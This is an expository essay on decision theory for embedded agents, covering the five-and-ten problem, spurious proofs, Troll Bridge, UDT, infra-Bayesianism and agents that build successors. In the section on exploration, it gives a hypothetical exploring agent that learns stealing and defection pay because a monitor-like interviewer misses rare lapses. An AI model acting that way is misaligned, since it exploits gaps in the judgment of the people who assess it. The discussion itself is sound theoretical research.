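A reader called Abe Dillon objected to all this in the comments under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post. He argued that an agent is by definition something that controls part of its environment, that a processor has a definite number of pins, and that Emmy shouldn't imagine she controls the other robot if she doesn't. Another reader, dxu, replied that nothing in physics marks some arrangements of matter as "input" and others as "output". The labels are a useful abstraction that fails in some cases. For instance, AIXI would let someone destroy its hardware in exchange for a tiny reward, because none of its hypotheses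 represents that hardware as AIXI itself.

Dillon's point about the second robot assumes that control means causal control, as CDT does. Knowing exactly which pins Emmy's processor has wouldn't settle whether she should treat her twin's move as fixed.

### The five-and-ten problem as a symptom

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the problem of logical counterfactuals with the five-and-ten problem. Their agent does the following:

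```
def A():
    search for proofs, up to some time limit, of sentences of the form
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if it finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

With a long enough search, the agent takes the five, by the Löbian argument that Slepnev had published in 2012, even though one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the ten by default. Slepnev's example used a separate program that looked for one particular sentence. This agent doesn't need one, because any proof with x > y makes it return 5.

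Several readers asked why the argument doesn't also work for the mirror-image sentence, "taking the ten yields 10 and taking the five yields 0". It doesn't because the agent's code takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, but takes the ten only if it finds no such proof, and PA can't rule out such a proof without in effect proving its own consistency. Demski added that a programmer could build in a preference for the five without noticing, since people who write theorem provers don't usually expect the order of search to affect which theorems are true.

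Another reader, Ian Televan, didn't see this as a failure. He thought it unsurprising that the agent doesn't take the best action, since the code doesn't instruct it to. Demski answered that a designer can't simply instruct the agent to maximize a function, because the problem doesn't supply one. The designer can only write something that seems likely to do well, and this code looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't heard of spurious proofs. He said that someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

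The Löbian proof, in which the proof-based agent's refusal makes its conditional true, is one example of a general pattern that Demski and Garrabrant call spurious counterfactuals. Another is a learning agent that never tests its low estimate of an action. In both cases the error is stable, and the agent can't correct it by thinking for longer.

All of this requires an agent that knows, or can work out, what it will do. The 2018 version suggests that an agent might know this because it is planning ahead or reasoning about a game. The 2020 version gives a simpler reason, that a sufficiently smart agent with access to its own source code can always deduce how it would behave. A logically omniscient agent can't avoid knowing this, and an agent with limited time may end up knowing it too.

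A reader of *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* doubted that Emmy could be certain of her own source code. Without that certainty, she would have a reason to keep looking until she found that the ten is worth ten. Dillon also complained that engineers gave up on logic-based systems long ago because they are too brittle for the real world.

The example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because everything about it is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money, yet nobody can say in general how the agent should work out what each choice would bring. They don't predict that future machines will get into trouble by inferring their own actions, or that anyone will write those machines in formal logic. In the closing part of *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, they say they mostly aren't trying to connect particular puzzles to particular AI failures. They think it would be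 bad if people built powerful AI systems while relying on concepts of agency that fail for any agent that is part of its world. They acknowledge that the case for needing insights into agency is long, and they don't make it there.

### Attempts to repair the agent

The agent above favors the five because it treats the two bills differently. It could instead search for any proof of what both actions yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better action according to the first proof it finds. This works in the simple problem, where proving that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10 takes only a few lines. But spurious proofs can be short too, and making the universe harder to predict, as with the pointless calculation that Slepnev imagined adding to U, lengthens only the genuine proof. The agent then finds the spurious one first.

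One reader of the full text suggested changing the logic instead. In relevance logic, a false premise doesn't imply everything, so "the agent takes the five" would no longer imply "if it takes the ten, it gets 0". This would block the usual derivation. It wouldn't help agents that estimate values from experience, though, because their mistakes about untaken actions don't come from how the logic defines implication.

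People also often suggest that a real agent could never be sure what it will do, since it can't know its hardware perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this doesn't help much. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the usual spurious reasoning to that 95% case. Second, uncertainty can make the counterfactuals well defined without making them sensible, as Soares and Fallenstein had shown with their cosmic ray example. An agent that expects to take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits will keep going left, and may never learn whether the right-hand path was better.

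The LessWrong user Gurkenglas defended a version of this remedy in a long exchange with Garrabrant under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post. In the proposal, the agent chooses a probability p of taking the ten, and p can never be exactly 0 or 1. It looks for a proof that its utility is some particular linear function of p. Suppose it finds a spurious proof that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0. It then makes p as small as it can, say ε, and the spurious function predicts

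(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 = 5 − 5ε.

What it actually gets is

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε.

The proof has led to a false prediction, so it no longer makes itself true, and the Löbian argument fails. Gurkenglas took ε to be infinitesimal, so that the agent never really takes the worse action.

Garrabrant answered that this adds exploration, not just uncertainty. It also gives the agent private randomness that is guaranteed to have no connection with anything else, and this amounts to handing it CDT's counterfactuals ready-made. He illustrated the danger by adding a twin. You and an exact copy each face the five-and-ten problem, and if you choose differently you both get nothing:

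1. You can prove that your twin does whatever you do, so your utility is 5 + 5p.
2. Suppose you can also prove that your twin takes the five. Then taking the ten would yield nothing, and your utility is 5 − 5p.
3. You now have two functions. The proposal doesn't cover this case, so Garrabrant assumes that you fall back on the five.
4. Your twin does the same. So a proof that you both take the five would make you both take it, and Löb's theorem supplies the proof.

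The rule that "there is always a chance" of acting otherwise protected the agent from proofs about itself, but in this case the agent got the same information from a proof about something else.

Gurkenglas replied that the twin has its own random element, so you can't prove that the two of you match. If each of you takes the ten with probability 1 − ε, your expected utility is 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², or nearly 10. But this formula is quadratic, so utility is no longer linear in the probability you choose. Garrabrant had already said that he didn't know where the agent was supposed to assume linearity. If the agent proves that p is ½ and that its utility is 7.5, it has only one point, and many lines pass through that point. It can identify the right line only if it already knows how to replace its own choice with a different one.

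Garrabrant thought the chicken rule was the natural place to look for a fix, but he had a doubt about that too, because the rule was designed for agents that know everything their axioms imply. An agent with a patchy theorem prover might never prove "I take the five" and yet prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule wouldn't apply to the second sentence, which would work just as well in a spurious proof.

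Another remedy is the exploration that Garrabrant had studied with logical inductors. It has to be unpredictable even to the agent, because an agent that could tell when it wasn't about to explore could treat those occasions as a separate kind of case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. The 2018 version covered the idea in a few sentences and said that forced exploration doesn't show the agent what the world would be like if it took the action deliberately. Dillon couldn't see why the agent's intention should affect the result.

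The 2020 version answers this with the example of applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone occasionally explores at random. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, and she is an excellent judge of character or can read your source code. If you steal only as a rare random experiment, she may not be able to foresee it, or may not think a single lapse is worth punishing. You keep the job and the loot, so you learn that stealing pays. But if you then become someone who steals whenever it pays, she will see that and won't hire you. Garrabrant's exploring agent had learned to defect in the same way.

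People can learn about actions without trying most of them. As one commenter pointed out, someone with a report due in the morning doesn't need to try staying up all night and then driving to work, because she has heard what happened to others who did. But an AI that was the first of its kind would have no similar systems to learn from.

### The view from outside

Anyone reading about the five-and-ten problem can see that taking the ten would yield ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is easy because we are in Alexei's position, outside the problem. They stated the problem first, then supplied an agent, and could try another when that one did badly. A problem that accepts different agents is a world with a hole where the agent goes. They say that dividing the world this way is "most of the work", and whoever states the problem has already done it. The agent inside doesn't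 have this division to rely on, because it can't observe how the world depends on its action.

This might suggest that there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents or their designers invent. Demski had come close to this view in 2017, when he defended policy selection. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Garrabrant allow that we may be fooling ourselves about correct counterfactuals, but they don't think calling counterfactuals subjective explains anything. Intelligent agents do make decisions in the real world, and they must be doing something when they decide. A theory that leaves counterfactuals up to the agent would still need to distinguish the ones that lead to good decisions, since the agent that takes the five also invented its counterfactuals.

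People have no difficulty taking the ten. A reader of MIRI's blog asked in 2018 why this was so hard to formalize, and Demski's reply reappears in the revised text. Suppose you know you will take the ten and ask what would happen if you took the five. The answer is easy if you think only about the money, but if you also think about the sort of person you are, you may conclude something absurd, such as that you would have to be blind. This does no harm because you still take the ten. A formal agent, however, can know that it will take the five and make its absurd predictions about taking the ten.

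Televan called his own method selectively blind, because he imagines choosing the worse option without noticing that he never would. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition. An agent that ignored its own source code and reasoned only about its surroundings would also take the $10. It is hard to specify exactly what an agent should ignore, because one that ignores too much will fail to recognize a copy of itself.

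A reader called Shmi proposed dropping the question of what the agent would have gotten by taking the five. An agent could examine its algorithm, see that it takes the ten, and stop there, because anything that took the five would be a different agent. Nesov asked what the agent should do if it found that it takes the five. It has to be built to respond somehow to either result, and it could respond to this one by taking the ten, as the chicken rule requires. Shmi thought such a result would only show that the agent needed a better way to examine algorithms.

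Better methods don't solve this, however. Suppose an agent always acts according to the examination's prediction. Then "it takes the five" and "it takes the ten" would each be accurate if predicted, because the agent would fulfill either prediction, so accuracy alone doesn't favor the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about predictors in the section on Newcomblike problems, which they expanded in 2020. If a predictor tells you what you will do and you tend to go along with it, she can control you by choosing which accurate prediction to announce. If you would always do the opposite of what she announced, she can't make an accurate announcement. You choose how you would respond to each possible announcement, though not which one she makes, and you can set up those responses to your advantage.

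Demski and Garrabrant distinguish the two kinds of problem by shape. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has to cut one piece shaped like itself out of the world, whereas a Newcomblike problem contains several pieces of roughly that shape. It seems natural to say that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how to make this precise.

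### Keeping a secret

An agent's responses to what it might be told involve observation counterfactuals, which are about what would be the case if the agent had observed something different. In the 2020 revision, Demski and Garrabrant explicitly distinguish these from action counterfactuals, which are about what would happen if the agent acted differently. They illustrate observation counterfactuals with a card game.

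Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If Bob's real degree of belief that the card is high is q, he expects to lose

(1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)²,

which is smallest when p = q, so he does best to say what he believes. Alice wants him to believe that the card is low. They play once. Bob is in another room and can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

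Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know what it means when she shows nothing. Here is what each policy costs her once Bob has worked it out:

| Alice's policy | Card is low | Card is high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
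| Show only a high card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show the card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

Bob stays at p = ½ only if Alice's policy is never to show her card. Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to that policy. Once she has seen a low card, the commitment costs her 25 cents, and she knows it would have saved her 75 cents only if the card had been high. An agent that updates on the card and then chooses will show it. UDT chooses the policy from the prior, so it keeps the card hidden.

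Demski and Garrabrant say the game is equivalent to the counterfactual mugging. But it has no Omega offering strange bargains, so nobody can dismiss it by suspecting a trick. Alice faces only another person, Bob, who understands her, and the problem depends on that understanding. If Bob wrongly believed that she never shows her card, she could show the low ones and hide the high ones, and lose only 12.5 cents on average.

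### What the earlier self could not foresee

UDT does well in the card game and in Newcomblike problems, and Demski and Garrabrant wonder whether people do something like it without realizing. But it has the agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might end up in. Alice can do this because there are only two cards, and a Bayesian agent can because its prior already includes every possibility it will ever consider. Emmy can't, because she is smaller than her world and will sometimes have to think of possibilities that had never occurred to her. Her earlier self therefore didn't know enough to make all her decisions.

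A reader, Liam Donovan, asked why this should matter, since Emmy could commit in general terms to following UDT and work out what it recommends when a problem comes up. Demski replied in the comments on his and Garrabrant's post that she would then have to do a particular calculation, with a particular prior for evaluating policies. Postponing the calculation doesn't give her that prior. A Bayesian prior has to list its possibilities more explicitly than a logical inductor's beliefs do, and a list that fits inside Emmy's head will leave out the real world.

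Realizability is the assumption that the true world is on the agent's list of hypotheses. Bayesian reasoning doesn't entirely depend on it. One can think of each hypothesis as an expert, and of its probability as the agent's trust in that expert. If the agent gives expert h a starting probability of π(h), the agent's total logarithmic score for its predictions is never worse than the expert's by more than log(1/π(h)). With a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, the gap is at most 10 bits, however long the predictions go on. This bound holds even if every expert on the list is wrong about the world.

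The guarantee covers only predictions of what the agent actually observes, but an agent choosing a policy must also compare what would happen under policies it won't follow. Demski and Garrabrant explain that without realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's confidence may swing between hypotheses forever, and it may get the causal structure of the world wrong. Even for AIXI, the known proofs that its actions are good assume realizability. The argument that exploration teaches an agent realistic counterfactuals assumes it too.

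## 2019 to 2026: the Troll Bridge problem and later accounts of counterfactuals

When *Embedded Agency* came out, the chicken rule was still the main protection against spurious proofs for an agent that knows everything its axioms imply. Sam Eisenstat had found a problem in which the rule leads to a strange proof. His version was abstract and hard to search for, so Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge* (2019) with a story he thinks Benson-Tilsen invented.

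An agent would like to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying on this side is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For an agent that relies on PA, the clearest example of a dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, so the world is

```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
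    return 0
```

The agent searches for proofs from the best outcome down, as modal UDT does, and tries crossing before staying. This search has the chicken rule built in, and with it the agent correctly takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem.

### The proof that the bridge will explode

Let P be the sentence "if A crosses, U returns −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves P and that A crosses.
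2. PA proves from the code of U that staying yields 0. So A crosses only if PA also proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
3. Either result contradicts P, so PA proves that A doesn't cross.
4. Having refuted "A crosses", PA also proves "if A crosses, U returns 10". The agent checks that sentence first and crosses, and PA can verify that it does.
5. PA now proves both that A crosses and that it doesn't. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
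6. So if PA proves P, P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays. The chain of worlds gives the same result:

| World | Agent | Is PA inconsistent there? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crosses | yes | −10 |
| 1 and up | stays | no | 0 |

In the earlier spurious proofs, PA proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, so every claim about the consequences of that action followed. In the Troll Bridge problem, the chicken rule works as intended, so PA can't prove that the agent stays. But the only world in which the agent crosses is world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the troll strikes.

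Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski does not object to the refusal to cross, since PA can't prove its own consistency, and so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe.

A commenter noted that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. For instance, if the search checks staying first, the agent stays at world 0, crosses at every later world, and gets 10. Demski answered that one can adapt the troll to the agent, since the troll's general rule is to punish an agent that crosses for a bad reason. He also found it worrying that such a small detail could determine whether the agent reasons sensibly.

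Eisenstat was originally arguing against Garrabrant's conjecture that if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q would happen if P were true. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a risky action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and a safe action yields 5. PA proves that the risky action yields 0 and has no proof that it doesn't. The conjecture therefore implies that the risky action would yield 0, although PA is almost certainly consistent.

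### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to cross without a proof of safety. In Demski's second version, the agent gives probability zero to anything PA refutes and chooses as follows:

```
def A():
    if P(A() = cross) == 0: return cross
    if P(A() = stay) == 0: return stay
    return the action with higher expected utility (stay if tied)
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of what PA proves, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. Since crossing didn't look better, the agent must have crossed because of the first line, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, the conditional "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is true if it is provable, so by Löb's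 theorem it is provable.

This agent makes a mistake, because it would have been safe if it had crossed on the basis of expected utility. It would make the same mistake however little harm the explosion did. If the explosion had a utility of -0.000001, an agent that gave it a 1% chance would value crossing at about 9.9, but Demski's agent would still stay because it is certain of the explosion.

One reader suggested that an agent with limited reasoning, confident but not certain of its own consistency, would cross the bridge. Demski replied that such an agent becomes certain of anything it sees proved, and that the Troll Bridge proof is short enough for it to find.

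Exploration doesn't help either. As with logical inductors, it amounts to a looser chicken rule. An agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it's a good idea, so the natural troll for an exploring agent punishes exploration too.

The proof for an exploring agent is similar. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. Demski says that a logical inductor with exploration might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop. He doesn't give the full derivation for inductors. In an earlier discussion, a skeptic had asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. The answer was that the trader would lose all its money because of the proof, provided the inductor becomes certain of each sentence as soon as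 it is proved.

A program that learns by trial and error, without logic, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes its experiments. But if it starts by believing that crossing is good, it crosses, gets 10, and keeps crossing. An agent that respects proofs fails to cross whatever it believes at the start.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

A reader of Demski's post restated the agent's argument in a way that makes it sound sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that it is consistent. That would mean it is inconsistent and the bridge will explode, so it had better not cross.

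Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against the move. She should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish.

The reader replied that a player who has made several bad moves today has good reason to avoid plans that need skill. Demski agreed, but he thought the inference makes no sense if the player's only reason for calling the move foolish is that she would play badly after making it. He granted that the proof-based agent might be like the sensible player, because it never takes a risk it can't prove safe. He still thought the probabilistic agent's reasoning was circular, because that agent could take a calculated risk.

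Another commenter distinguished the agent's position from an observer's. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because it would do this only if something had gone wrong. But the agent is deciding whether to step onto the bridge, and shouldn't treat its own choice as evidence that something has gone wrong. Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion for this reason. Like EDT, a proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed the action.

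One commenter proposed that the agent could avoid the harmful argument by stopping before completing it, and also suggested a way for the agent to roll back its beliefs after a harmful thought. Demski objected that the proof is short, while an agent's early beliefs are too unreliable to tell it when to stop. He also described a predictor that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realized that it does so. An agent that realizes this and then erases the thought will be punished without knowing how to earn the reward. Deciding when to stop thinking is again the problem of logical updatelessness.

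Demski uses the case to test theories of counterfactuals and doesn't expect real systems to meet trolls. The chicken rule protects an agent from ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common, but an agent that uses the rule can't cross the bridge.

### Counterfactuals that need not respect proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes to block the argument by separating the expected utility conditional on crossing, which has to respect proofs, from a counterfactual expectation, which the agent learns separately and uses to choose. EDT treats the two as a single quantity.

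The proposal builds on Eisenstat's view of counterfactuals, which Demski explains by an analogy with probability. The axioms of probability rule out incoherent beliefs but don't determine what anyone should believe about the weather. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise consist of a few constraints. One is that the agent's counterfactual prediction about the action it takes must match what happens, but its predictions about other actions could be almost anything.

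Demski thought this too permissive, because it allows an agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem forever. He also argued that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept one by one but that together are certain to lose money. Eisenstat came to agree. Demski therefore wants the two expectations to be equal in every situation that actually arises, but allows them to differ in situations the agent only supposes.

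Suppose PA proves that crossing the bridge yields −10. The conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation may stay at 10. If the agent still crosses, it may be because crossing looks good, in which case the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. A proof that the bridge would explode therefore no longer implies that it would, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. PA then doesn't prove that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, and the two expectations never actually differ.

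A commenter found it alarming that, within the supposition, the agent relies on a prediction its own theory has refuted. Demski accepted this as a consequence of the solution. He argued that any expectation that fully respects proofs leads back to the Löbian argument, and that an agent with a long record of safe crossings has evidence for its prediction. One could also design a troll that punishes any gap between the two expectations. Demski considers this unfair because it punishes any agent that decides differently from EDT, and EDT agents don't cross.

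He had not constructed such a theory, and he described an obstacle to learning the right counterfactuals from experience. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, $10 or nothing in the large one, and a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. A trader who thinks causally expects $5 from one-boxing and $6 from two-boxing. A trader who thinks the prediction follows the choice expects $10 from one-boxing and $1 from two-boxing. The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the second trader predicted.

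The second trader still may not profit. If most of the money in the market backs the causal view, market prices will imply that the large box was full and that two-boxing would have brought $11. The second trader, who bet on $1, then loses money even though nobody saw the result of two-boxing. Refunding bets on actions the agent doesn't take would solve this, but bets constructed in the usual way respond to proofs, and the agent fails at the bridge again. Demski left open whether another construction exists. Even if one does, it wouldn't make the agent updateless, so the agent would not pay in the counterfactual mugging.

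### Counterfactuals that people construct

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, sets out to give logical counterfactuals a philosophical foundation and questions whether there are correct ones to find. In his view, a complete description of the universe and the agent leaves only one possible decision, so people must construct the alternatives. He compares the search for a single true definition to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Several definitions might be useful for different purposes.

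In Leong's own construction, we forget enough about a program that more than one output is consistent with what we still know. We can then compare the resulting worlds without making the impossible supposition that the program returns something it doesn't. In the five-and-ten problem, we might forget the agent's code and remember only the two bills and what they are worth.

As with Televan's selective blindness, the difficulty is deciding what to forget. Demski objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem. Leong replied that people who allow impossible suppositions must also justify their choices, including which impossible actions to consider. Demski thought choosing the actions was easy, because a robot's designer knows which commands its motors accept, even if nobody knows what each would lead to.

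They also wanted different things from a theory. Leong wanted a standard that an outside observer with a full description of the world could use to judge whether an agent had chosen well. Demski wanted a method the agent itself could use, and pointed out that the observer is also part of the world and will never have a full description of it. Leong later came to think that counterfactuals are circular, because we seem unable to explain them without using them.

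*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* proposes a related rule, under which an agent may suppose a mathematical claim only while it doesn't know the claim to be false. This prevents the agent from deriving everything from a known contradiction. But once an agent has worked out its own action, it has no valid counterfactuals for the other actions, which is the case that caused trouble from the start. The rule also conflicts with Soares and Fallenstein's example about internet security, where the question of what would follow if P equaled NP still seems to have an answer after someone proves that they differ.

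### Proving things about an edited agent

Another approach keeps the proof search but changes which sentences the agent tries to prove. *Embedded Agency* describes a proposal of this kind for repairing the five-and-ten agent, in which the world is a function U(X) that takes an agent X as input. The agent makes two copies of its own code, one edited to return 5 in this situation and the other to return 10, and looks for proofs of what U returns for each copy.

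These proofs are easy because each edited copy just returns a fixed answer. None of the sentences refers to what the original agent returns, so its choice can't make them true, and Löb's theorem gives no spurious proof. The method also handles the bridge reasonably. For a copy that always crosses, U returns 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't. PA can prove neither, so the agent finds no proof of what crossing would return and doesn't conclude that the bridge would explode.

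A commenter pointed out that editing the agent in this way is essentially CDT's intervention. The edit therefore misses a disguised copy of the agent written directly into U.

The edited copies can also mislead the agent about other programs. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against PrudentBot. A copy that always cooperates is a CooperateBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and the copy gets 0. A copy that always defects gets 1. The agent therefore defects, although PrudentBot cooperates with some programs that reason their way to cooperation. The proposal acknowledges this kind of failure and suggests requiring other agents to treat a fixed commitment like a decision made on the spot, on the grounds that a program that refuses to reward commitments gives nobody a reason to make them. But the designer of one agent can't impose this rule on other people's agents.

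### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, changes what counts as a hypothesis. It deals with two difficulties that *Embedded Agency* had described: the true world may be too complicated for any hypothesis the agent can consider, and the world may contain something that predicts the agent. Kosoy discussed the framework on the podcast AXRP in 2021, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) introduced her as a research associate at MIRI.

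An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the set might contain all distributions in which every second bit the agent sees is 0, with no restriction on the other bits. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, as if an adversary called Murphy picked the distribution from the set. If the agent can learn a class of such properties and the world has one of them, the agent does at least as well in the long run as that property guarantees.

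Appel explains in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* how to represent a predictor. We write down one world for each policy the predictor might expect, and let Murphy choose among them. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an imaginary infinite reward, which Appel calls Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem this gives

| | World that expects one box | World that expects both boxes |
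|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite |
| Agent takes both boxes | infinite | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the world that is worst for the agent, which is always the one with the correct prediction. The worst case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. It never has to consider what its code would do if it returned something else, because each world contains a fixed prediction.

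Appel proves that the method chooses exactly as UDT does for a single world that depends on the agent's policy. For a set of such worlds, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He admits that his treatment of the standard problems is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. The more interesting question is whether an agent could learn that hypothesis.

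The infra-Bayesian treatment of Troll Bridge adds a small chance that the agent does the opposite of what it intends. With a 1% chance of error and a troll that punishes accidental crossings, intending to cross has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and intending to stay has an expected value of 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1, so the agent crosses. Demski doubts that this explains much, because the infra-Bayesian agent isn't required to believe what it can prove, so the Löbian argument doesn't arise. He thinks such an agent might handle the bridge well by discarding hypotheses that do badly, but that this wouldn't show how an agent that does reason logically should think about the problem. A defender of the framework suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

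A later version, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, replaces infinite reward with missing probability. Probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part represents a logical contradiction. When the agent acts against the prediction, that branch disappears and adds nothing to the agent's expected loss. Murphy, who chooses the world to make that loss high, therefore has no reason to choose one whose branches disappear.

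In the paper's version of evidential blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000, and the blackmailer asks for $1,000. The expected losses are:

| | World that expects payment | World that expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Agent refuses | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The zero comes from a world in which the message arrives only if there are termites. An agent that pays on receiving the message contradicts the prediction, which removes the costly branch. The agent refuses to pay because refusing gives it a better worst case. It does pay in the counterfactual mugging.

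It fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a perfect predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees that box full. Even if the agent would leave the $1,000, Murphy can choose the world in which the predictor expects it to take both boxes. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot contradict the prediction. The agent therefore expects an empty box whatever its policy, and takes the $1,000.

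This problem violates a condition called pseudocausality, which fails when the best policy differs from a worse one only in situations that never occur under the worse one. The condition holds again if the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. If she wrongly fills the box 1% of the time, the agent will sometimes see a full box, leave the $1,000, and contradict the prediction. After 500 rounds, less than 1% of the probability in Murphy's bad world remains. Over enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy.

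The framework's advantage over FDT is that it can be written as a program that learns from its surroundings. If the agent's hypotheses include the right model of Newcomb's problem, it must learn to one-box to do well over many rounds. Someone still has to supply a class of hypotheses in which predictions can depend on policies. These hypotheses partly replace the arrows in FDT's graphs, but the agent can use experience to choose among them.

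### Agents that trust their successors

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor also needs to judge decisions it hasn't yet made. Researchers call a property "tiling" if an agent that has it would choose to pass it on to its successors. Early work on tiling studied agents that act only after proving that their actions meet some standard. Such an agent would like to trust its successor's proofs, but by Löb's theorem it can't prove in general that everything its own theory proves is true.

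Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that any such agent would preserve its properties. The results for UDT in *Understanding Trust* begin to address this question. Whether an agent keeps its design also depends on its counterfactuals. In 2021 Demski expected that an agent free to hold causal counterfactuals would keep its design only if it ruled out Newcomblike problems, and that it should rewrite itself if it thought it might face one.
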